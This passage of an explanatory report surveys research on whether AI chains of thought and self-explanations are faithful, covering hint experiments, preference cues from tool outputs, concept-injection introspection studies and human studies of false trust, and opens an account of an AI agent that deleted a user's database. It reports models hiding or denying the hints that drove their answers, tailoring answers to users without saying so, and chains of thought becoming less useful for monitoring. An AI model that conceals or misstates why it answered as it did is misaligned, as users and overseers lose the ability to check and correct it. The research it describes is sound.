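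People who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search in *Lie to Me* found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, including the hint.

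Exam hints are also unusually easy to notice. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with public weights on matters of judgment, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained a cue to the user's preference, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or notes. The cue either summarized the preference or left the model to infer it.

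Gema and colleagues measured how often models that followed the preference wrote in their chain of thought that they were tailoring the answer. All 15 models did this less often when the cue came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The exact rates again depended on the judge, but the pattern held with a second judge from another developer. Experiments that put a plain hint in the user's message may therefore overstate how often assistants that read a person's mail disclose such tailoring.

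The researchers also instructed the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. They then compared how often models followed a preference without reporting it when the cue came from a tool and when it came from the user's message. The instruction narrowed the gap between these two rates in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message. Asking a model to be more forthcoming is therefore not a reliable fix.

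Written reasoning can also be unfaithful without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Arcuschin and colleagues, looks for inconsistencies in models' answers to ordinary test questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be bad, and the shared "yes" suggests that something other than the arguments influenced the answers. Reasoning models did better but were not entirely faithful.

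### What an omission shows

Suppose an exam question asks which of four drugs suits a patient. Without a hint, the model chooses C. When the prompt adds that a professor favors B, the model chooses B and writes three sentences about B's advantages. All three may be true, and they may give good justifying reasons that a student could learn from. But B had the same advantages when the model chose C, so they can't explain on their own why it chose B this time. The professor's opinion made the difference, just as the unfamiliar link, not the urgent wording, made the difference between the choir's two reminders.

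Because of the omission, someone checking the answer can't see what it depends on. If she knew about the professor's influence, she could predict that the model would have chosen D had the professor favored D. The three sentences instead suggest that only new facts about the drugs would change its choice.

It is less clear whether the written reasons influenced the answer. A blog post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of the experiment by Turpin and colleagues. If the hint changes the answer but none of the chains of thought mention it, the comparison holds the chain roughly constant, so the hint must affect the answer by some other route. But two chains that both omit the hint can still differ in other ways. The professor's opinion may have led the model to write more about B's advantages, and those sentences may then have led it to choose B.

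Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this possibility. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought that the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question with a hint and c′ the chain that the model writes for that version. P(x, c) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question x and chain c. The hint's influence then has two parts, each averaged over many questions:

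Direct effect = P(x′, c) − P(x, c)

Indirect effect = P(x, c′) − P(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the question but keep the chain of thought that the model wrote with the hint present. If the hinted answer is still more probable than before, the chain carries part of the hint's influence. For hints from a professor, this was true of all three small models they tested, even though the chains did not acknowledge the hint. When the hint was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger, so those chains look more like rationalizations.

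Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They also sampled many answers to each question. Among 16 attempts that followed the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B acknowledged it at least once for nearly 90 per cent of questions. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts barely helped with the less personal hints. Even the best result doesn't help users much, because they normally see one chain of thought and can't know whether another attempt would have mentioned the hint. The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect acknowledgements found only 31 per cent of those they had identified by hand. Their findings held when they repeated some of their tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words.

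Their distinction is sound, but a chain of thought can influence the answer and still be false. Haiku multiplied its written 0.8 by 5, so the 0.8 probably helped to produce the final 4. A test of indirect effects would then count in favor of the chain of thought. But the model presented the 0.8 as the cosine when it had got the number by dividing the user's answer by 5. Misstating where a number came from is worse than leaving it out, and so is denying outright that a hint was used. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reports of reasoning models that used a hint in a question and then wrote that they had seen none.

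A user who suspects that a model has merely agreed with her can start a new conversation and ask again without giving her own answer, preferably several times because answers vary. If the model's answer changes consistently, she has learned that it depended on hers, whatever the chain of thought contained. This works only for influences she thinks to remove, and she may not know, for example, that an old email affected the answer.

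### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that researchers have drawn too bleak a conclusion from these experiments. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that a model can't do without writing out the steps. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its reasoning. If the hint takes several steps to decipher, the model has to write those steps in its chain of thought.

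To test this, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, an email poses a riddle about a donkey eating pasta, and a reply mentions that the target answer is the riddle's solution plus 4. METR measured how well each model could decipher a clue when it had to answer immediately. The simple clues METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests, such as a professor's opinion, were trivial for every model. The usual hint experiments therefore measure faithfulness where models least need written reasoning.

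METR also made it harder for a model to reach the right answer by luck. It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. METR found only three in which a model may have failed both to mention the clue and to show the steps of deciphering it, and even those were doubtful. This is strong evidence for the scratchpad view, at least for the three models tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B). However, the models often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them rely on the clues, and that prompt could also have made them mention the clues more often.

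The result also depends on METR's generous definition of faithfulness, which counts a chain of thought as faithful if it shows all the main steps, even if it misstates where they came from. In METR's illustration, a model follows a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2 but writes that the calculation came to it in a dream. This chain of thought shows how the model got 23 but gives a false explanation of why it used those numbers. When METR required the model to mention the clue, it often didn't, even when the clue was complex.

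For many purposes, detecting that a model used a clue is enough. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. o3 recognized 99.3 per cent of the runs in which the model had used a clue, and correctly classified 96.2 per cent of those without one. It did almost as well with trivial clues, probably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when the working doesn't lead to it.

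When the question is a matter of opinion, there is no such giveaway. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to detect answers that other models had tailored to a user's preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when it came from a tool. A model can lean towards what a user wants to hear without writing anything down, so METR's argument gives no reason to expect the chain of thought to reveal it.

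The scratchpad argument also applies to fewer tasks as models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that, in OpenAI's tests, the chains of thought of its new model GPT-6 Astra were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models.

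## A word the model did not choose: whether its own account reports its internal state

Someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer can ask it. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows that a fluent self-report can be false. It is harder to show that a self-report is informative, because a model can imitate the self-descriptions in its training texts. A researcher has to know what was happening inside the model and check whether the report changes when the internal state does.

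Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by planting known patterns of activity in nine of Anthropic's Claude models, of which Opus 4.1 was the newest. (Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic, also led the study of 36 + 59.)

### An inserted word

In one experiment, the model reads a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and is asked for the word that comes to mind. Lindsey writes "bread" as the model's reply, then asks the model whether it meant that word or whether it was an accident. The model usually apologizes and correctly calls the word an accident.

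The model could reach this verdict by working out afresh, from the sentence, that "bread" is an unlikely reply. It could also draw on activity from when it first read the sentence, which may already have contained a prediction of its own reply. To tell these apart, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in that earlier activity. The pattern for a word w is

v(w) = a(w) − average of a over other words

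where a(w) is the activity at one layer just before the model answers the request "Tell me about w". Lindsey added a multiple of v("bread") to the model's activity on the sentence about the painting, leaving the text unchanged. The model now tended to say that it had meant to say "bread".

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and measured how often the model called the word an accident. The three conditions were no planted concept, the concept that matched the inserted word, and the concept of another random word. The matching concept lowered the rate below that in the other two conditions, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the effect. Planting the concept after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. The drop was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and many other models showed a smaller one.

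When the model accepted the word, it also gave a reason. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that the model claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the crooked painting. The model later withdrew this strange explanation, but in another conversation it invented a more plausible reason and stood by it.

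The model's claim that it meant to use the word depended on its earlier internal activity, but its explanation of why was made up. The claim that it meant to use the word was also false, since Lindsey had chosen the word. A self-report can draw on internal evidence and still be false if that evidence is misleading.

It is less certain that the evidence was an intention. The planted concept may have changed what the sentence meant to the model, so that "bread" became a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model might copy words accurately while also associating them with the planted concept. The experiment does show that the verdict depends on more than the visible text.

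### How often the access works

In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activity, injected the concept for one of 50 words, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. But that success rate is too low for someone to rely on this method to check a particular answer.

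The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent. Only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the planted concept. An ordinary user has no reason to explain concept injection before asking, and so would learn very little from a yes answer.

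The inserted-word test worked best slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, and the injected-thought test about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this to suggest several narrow mechanisms rather than a general ability to examine internal states. For example, checking whether a word was expected would help a model notice when a user has written part of its reply to get around a refusal.

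Models may also be capable of more than they show by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study of injected thoughts, reports that detection improved by about 50 per cent when researchers removed the internal patterns behind refusals, and by about 75 per cent when they added a pattern trained for the purpose. It also found that the ability comes from later phases of training, not the first.

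### People who defend choices they did not make

Psychologists had already found people giving confident but mistaken accounts of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, so they rely on everyday theories about what would plausibly cause such judgments. On this account, outsiders who only imagine the situation tend to give the same explanations because they use the same theories.

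In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually defended the choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

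The invented short story about bread resembles these explanations. But most people accepted the changed outcome when Johansson and colleagues changed nothing else, whereas the Claude models usually rejected the inserted word unless Lindsey also changed their internal activity. That doesn't show that models monitor themselves better than people do, because "bread" is an absurd response to a crooked painting, while both faces were reasonable choices. A fairer comparison would insert a word the model might well have chosen, such as "frame".

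Later work on speech suggests that people combine internal evidence with feedback. In an experiment by Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), participants named the colors of words while wearing headphones. The researchers sometimes replaced a participant's voice in real time with a recording of the same person saying a different color. With the best timing, participants missed about two-thirds of these exchanges, and in most of the cases they missed, they took the inserted word for their own. They noticed the other third, so they had some internal record of what they had meant to say, but what they heard often outweighed it. Self-reports can therefore contain internal evidence, but Nisbett and Wilson's findings mean that a speaker's confidence is a poor guide to how much.

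### Accurate reports and grounded reports

A self-report is accurate if it matches the facts about the model, and grounded if it is caused by the state or process it describes. If that state or process had been different, a grounded report would have been different too. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to. This report is accurate but not grounded, because the model did not inspect its own design.

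Lindsey adds that the influence must run inside the model rather than through text it has already written. A model might infer from its own strange replies that someone has tampered with it, but any other reader could infer the same.

Comparing a model's reports with its behavior tests only whether they are accurate. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a sign of grounding in Qwen3, a family of openly available models. They trained the models to choose on behalf of fictional characters with hidden preferences. A character called Gregor Samsa, for instance, might choose between washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other attributes. The right choice is the one with the higher value of

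U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

where each x is one attribute of the machine, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is how much Samsa cares about it. The researchers drew these preference weights at random, so common sense is no help in guessing them. During training, the model saw which option was right but never the weights.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weight it gave to each attribute. They compared these stated weights with the weights that best explained its choices. Atkinson and colleagues call a match between the two faithfulness, but it shows only that the model's report is accurate.

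Partway through training, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, already chose well. The weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the character's true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. But the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but not to report their weights accurately, and in two of them the reports tended to contradict the choices.

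The researchers think that the model starts to report its preferences accurately once training stores them in layers early enough for its existing machinery for describing things to use them. An experiment on the model with 14 billion parameters supports this. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate than when they also trained later layers.

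To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. Both members of a pair learned the same new character and chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every newly trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. This gave two lists of numbers, c and r, which they compared using

similarity = (c · r) ÷ (|c| × |r|)

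A value of 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 means the lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened. They switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the new training's effect this restored on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to restore the same share. This is good evidence that the accurate reporters' choices and reports use some of the same components.

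The measure can't yet certify an individual report. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is not strong evidence against a model. They also raise the possibility that a model with accurate reports and a low score reaches them in some ungrounded way. All the accurate reporters were built on one late version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on one early version, so some other difference between those versions could have contributed to the gap in scores.

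### Training a model to explain itself

The set-up with hidden preferences comes from *Self-Interpretability* by Plunkett and colleagues (2025). As Lindsey summarizes their work, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights and found that the models could state those weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Further training on self-reports made the statements more accurate. Such a statement could help a user predict, for example, which flat or loan the model would recommend next.

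This kind of training requires correct explanations, which the researcher works out from the model's behavior. But the training may change that behavior, and the explanations would then describe the model as it was before the change.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem mainly in Qwen3-8B, using the kind of hinted exam question from the last section. They trained the model to give a counterfactual answer about itself: if the hint were removed, how would its answer change? The training minimized

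error in the explanations + λ × change in the model's behavior

where λ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. The behavior still changed somewhat, and the training explanations stayed the same. Even so, the model's explanations fitted its new behavior better than the old behavior on which Guo and colleagues had trained them. In the cases where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behavior 79 per cent of the time.

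The figure was 82 per cent when the model explained how its moral judgment of a story depended on whether the story was in the first or third person, and 63 per cent when it explained how a refusal depended on the user's stated role. When λ was zero, the explanations instead fitted the old behavior better.

The training explanations can even come from a different model. Those from Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of examples, yet training on them produced explanations that fitted Qwen's own behavior best, although accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. In another test, Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions on which it could have had no prior opinion. It explained the effect of hints on these answers with 90.5 per cent accuracy, although its training in explanation had covered only ordinary questions.

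Some evidence also suggests that these explanations are grounded. Guo and colleagues copied activity from one question into another, at many positions in the model, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained with λ at zero.

The person checking a hinted exam answer would gain less from this than she might expect from the figures. She has to name the hint in her question, and if she knows about it, she can remove it and ask again. Guo and colleagues did not test whether self-explanation can find influences she hasn't thought of. They trained each model on a single type of cue and do not claim it has general access to its own computations.

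### What would count against a claim

Suppose a model follows an expert's hint and its later explanation doesn't mention the expert. The text alone can't show whether the process that wrote the explanation ignored the hint or used it without naming it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out what researchers would have to observe inside the model before claiming that an explanation draws on the real cause.

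The paper's test case uses 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Adding a sentence that attributed a wrong option to an expert made three small models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When Eftekharizadeh asked why they had chosen it, the models cited the expert in 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of their explanations.

Researchers usually offer three kinds of internal evidence that an explanation draws on a cause like this. Eftekharizadeh pairs each with a control, a comparison in which everything relevant stays as similar as possible but the identity of the cue (here, which option the expert favored) is missing or different. Only the effect beyond that of the control counts:

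specific effect = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Observation that would refute the inference |
|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same type, from the same layers, carry as much |
| Copying activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage changes the explanation | Activity from a run with a different cue changes it just as much |
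| Researchers can read the cue from a pattern in the activity, and editing the pattern changes the explanation | A pattern fitted to scrambled cue labels has a similar effect |

All three kinds of evidence looked favorable at first, but none held up against its control in the three main models. Copying activity from a run with the same cue changed a measure of the explanation by 0.194, but copying it from a run with a different cue changed the measure by 0.189. In Llama-3.2-3B, a pattern predicted the cue almost perfectly, and removing it had a measurable effect. But a pattern fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, and the standard requires less than half. A more common control, a random pattern with similar geometry, would not have revealed the problem.

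A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the edits using the real pattern were about 3 to 12 times larger than the control edits, which might account for the difference. The comparison also changed both which option the expert favored and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

A failed control doesn't show that the cue had no effect on the explanation, because the influence could run through a part of the model that nobody tested, so Eftekharizadeh's verdict is only "not established". The standard also requires researchers to choose the method, the layer and the pass mark before they look at the final results. Otherwise they can keep trying alternatives until one appears to work.

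The inserted-word experiment meets part of this standard. The claim that the model consulted its earlier activity about the word would have failed if a random concept had lowered the apology rate as much as the concept of bread, or if planting the concept after the word had worked as well as planting it before. But when Lindsey compared models, he used whichever layer and strength produced the largest drop in each model's apology rate. A stricter test would fix the layer and strength in advance and then use new sentences and words.

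## Exam solutions with explanations attached: whether the answer can be trusted

A student stuck on a physics problem asks a chatbot and gets an answer with a page of working. She can follow parts of the working, but she couldn't have produced it and can't tell whether the answer is right. If she asks why that is the answer, she wants help deciding whether to rely on it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people's ability to judge AI answers. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The participants knew enough to follow a solution, but most of the problems were too hard for them to solve. The researchers picked the problems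 so that each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. Participants said whether they thought each answer was correct, and were paid $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. The second also saw the model's whole chain of thought, and the third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The fourth read an explanation that argued for the answer, and the fifth read arguments for and against it.

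A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for the last two groups after R1 had answered, so they give justifying reasons and can't show how R1 reached its answer. For the fourth group, the researchers told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The arguments against an answer could also have just as little connection to R1's work. In one example, R1 had found the right value of an integral, and the argument against it listed mistakes that would have led to other options, such as a wrong sign, without showing that R1 had made any of them.

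### False trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the participant judged it correct:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would average 50 per cent false trust in this study. False trust means little without the share of right answers that people accept, because someone who rejected nearly everything could score very low on false trust while rejecting most of the right answers. The table gives both as percentages.

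| What participants saw | Answers judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 47.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 66.0 | 43.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Answer and chain of thought | 64.5 | 41.9 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Answer and summary of the chain | 58.5 | 43.6 | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 57.3 | 40.9 | 67.7 | 46.9 |

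Arithmetic confirms the last column. Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers accepted is the share judged correct × false trust ÷ 0.5. For the answer alone, this is 0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5, or 54.2 per cent.

The paper claims in its introduction that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in its figures, false trust was highest when participants saw no explanation and lower with every kind of explanation. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that participants who saw only the answer lacked the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations helped the other groups somewhat.

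People who read the chain of thought accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but about the same share of wrong ones. This doesn't fit the abstract's claim that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The claim fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, since its readers accepted more answers of both kinds, but the increase was 13.6 percentage points for right answers and only 3.8 for wrong ones.

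Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A simple measure of this is the share of right answers people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. The difference is 6.2 points for the answer alone, 15.0 for the summary, 16.0 for the one-sided explanation, 20.8 for the two-sided explanation and 21.0 for the chain of thought. By this measure, though, every explanation helped, and the chain of thought helped as much as the two-sided explanation. People who read both sides were more sceptical, so they rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

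These results are uncertain because the groups were small, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals for these comparisons. Participants who read both sides accepted wrong answers 7.3 percentage points less often than those who saw only the answer, but a rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published percentages, runs from about 21 points less to 7 points more. By the same calculation, the chain of thought could have raised acceptance of wrong answers by more than ten points. The calculation treats all judgements as independent, but each participant made eight, so the true intervals are probably wider. The study therefore neither establishes nor refutes the idea that chains of thought persuade people regardless of correctness.

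The stuck student most resembles the participants who said they could not solve a given problem. On those problems, people who saw only the answer judged 46.7 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 56.7 per cent for those who read arguments on both sides and 58.9 per cent for those who read the chain of thought. When participants thought they might solve the problem with more time, those who read arguments on both sides judged most accurately. These subgroups are even smaller, so the results are not firm grounds for preferring one format.

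The choice also depends on how often the model is wrong. If it were right nine times in ten and people otherwise behaved as they did in the study, readers of the chain of thought would judge 72 per cent of answers correctly and readers of both sides 66 per cent, while someone who accepted every answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. People would probably behave differently with a more reliable model, but as errors become rarer, scepticism catches fewer wrong answers and rejects more right ones. It may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

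### Feeling that one understands

Participants also said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Readers of the one-sided explanation said yes 83.0 per cent of the time, although a different model had written it, compared with 56.5 per cent for readers of the chain of thought. The experiments with hints showed that chains of thought can be unfaithful too, but R1 had at least written this one while working out its answer. The ratings therefore measured how plausible a text was rather than how faithful it was.

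When readers found the chain of thought helpful, they judged 86.7 per cent of answers to be correct, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were right. When they didn't, they judged 35.6 per cent of answers to be correct, and 66.7 per cent of their judgements were right. Palod and colleagues infer that helpful-seeming chains lead people to believe the answer. The reverse is also possible, because participants rated the chain after judging the answer and may have rated it more favourably if they had already accepted its conclusion.

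*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gives some support to this second reading. In its experiment, people read model reasoning with planted flaws. Whether they agreed with the model's verdict influenced their trust more than anything else, even when the reasoning was bad, and people who trusted the model more found fewer of the flaws.

### Right and wrong advice, measured separately

Other experiments have recorded how people respond to both right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

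The explanations had a significant effect when the advice was right but not when it was wrong. According to the paper, this contrast shouldn't be taken as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. It doesn't show that the two effects differ, and people may have become slightly more willing to follow any advice.

Doctors are in a better position than the student because they can compare the advice with what they know and see. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification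 for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations diagnosed correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who received little or no explanation. But when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with a step-by-step explanation and 30.6 per cent with the barest format. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors.

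Some of the improvement may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it explained step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't. The improvement remained after a statistical correction for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues included only the cases that GPT-4 had got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed the cases where the format could matter most.

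Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a list of five diagnoses. They adopted the top diagnosis 80.0 per cent of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. Arguments against an exam answer seem to make readers more critical. The list didn't, perhaps because it gave only arguments in favour of each diagnosis. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

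Expertise gives some protection against an AI's mistakes. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin conditions. Explanations led lay people to defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced.

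Fluent written explanations may be especially risky for people new to AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. When participants with no AI experience had chosen correctly and the AI then suggested a wrong answer with a written explanation, they switched to it 73.3 per cent of the time. Participants with AI experience switched from correct to wrong answers most often when the explanation was a bar chart, 59.0 per cent of the time.

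### Explaining how language models work

A developer could tell users how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, instead of explaining a particular answer. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tried this with 500 adults in the United States. Everyone looked at five sample conversations of a chatbot answering health questions. A control group saw only the usual small-print warning that AI can make mistakes. Four other groups first read cards that described risks of language models and gave examples, framed either generally or around health.

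Two of these four groups also read cards explaining the mechanisms behind the risks, for instance that a model generates text by probability and that its statements are hard to trace to a source. Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to lower people's trust and make them more confident in deciding when to use a language model for health information.

The risk cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Adding the mechanism cards had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.071) or confidence (p = 0.773). Still, the mechanism cards quite possibly reduced trust slightly. A second statistical test gave p = 0.046, and the estimated reduction was 0.21 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.41).

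The result also can't show whether a mechanistic answer about a particular output would help, because the cards described language models in general and would have been equally true of a sound reply about knee pain and a dangerous one. No one in the study had to judge whether a reply was right. Lower trust might have made people reject bad advice, good advice or both. Zhou and colleagues point out that feeling confident about when to use a model is different from deciding well.

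Participants' comments suggest why general information may be hard to use. Many wrote that people should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some doubted the mechanism cards because of their own experience. One objected that chatbots do sometimes name their sources. In an exploratory analysis, the risk cards raised confidence only among people who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge.

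### Telling right answers from wrong ones

More trust is good only if the advice deserves it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure these things, uses a definition of appropriate reliance with two parts: people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and they act on the difference. Bayes' rule shows what an explanation must do to help with the first part. Let E be everything the reader can notice about the explanation. Then

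odds that the answer is right, given E = odds before reading × P(E if right) ÷ P(E if wrong)

If a model can write an equally convincing explanation for a wrong answer, the last two terms cancel and the odds stay the same. The one-sided explanations of the exam answers risked this, because V3 had to defend whatever answer it was given. They could still help a reader who noticed a bad step, which is why the same text can be informative for a radiologist but useless for a patient.

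A proof that the student can check would pass this test even if it weren't faithful to how the model got the answer. A faithful mechanistic answer doesn't help her if she can't tell the steps behind right answers from those behind wrong ones. Such an answer would help if it showed that the model had worked backwards from her own guess, as Haiku did with the cosine.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested explanations that did differ between good and bad replies. They showed 21 crowd workers pairs of replies to the same question, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then showed each pair again with true statements about each reply's sources or gaps, for example, that one reply had no traceable origin. Workers chose the better reply in 84 of 300 comparisons without these statements and in 165 with them.

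This is partly a test of whether people heed an accurate label, and a system that could always label its bad replies would have little reason to show them. Some workers may also have changed their minds just because they looked a second time. Even so, workers did not choose the better reply in 135 of the 300 comparisons with statements, and some said they preferred the reply that was clearer or easier to act on.

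Palod and colleagues cite a similar 2025 finding by Kim and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Someone who couldn't have solved the problem can still open a source or notice that a reply contradicts itself.

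## A deleted database: asking the agent what went wrong

A user whose AI system has just destroyed something wants to recover what was lost and prevent another loss. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, was in this position in July 2025. He was building an app for SaaStr with Replit, whose AI agent writes software from requests in plain language. Such an agent is a language model connected to a program that runs commands. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model continues.

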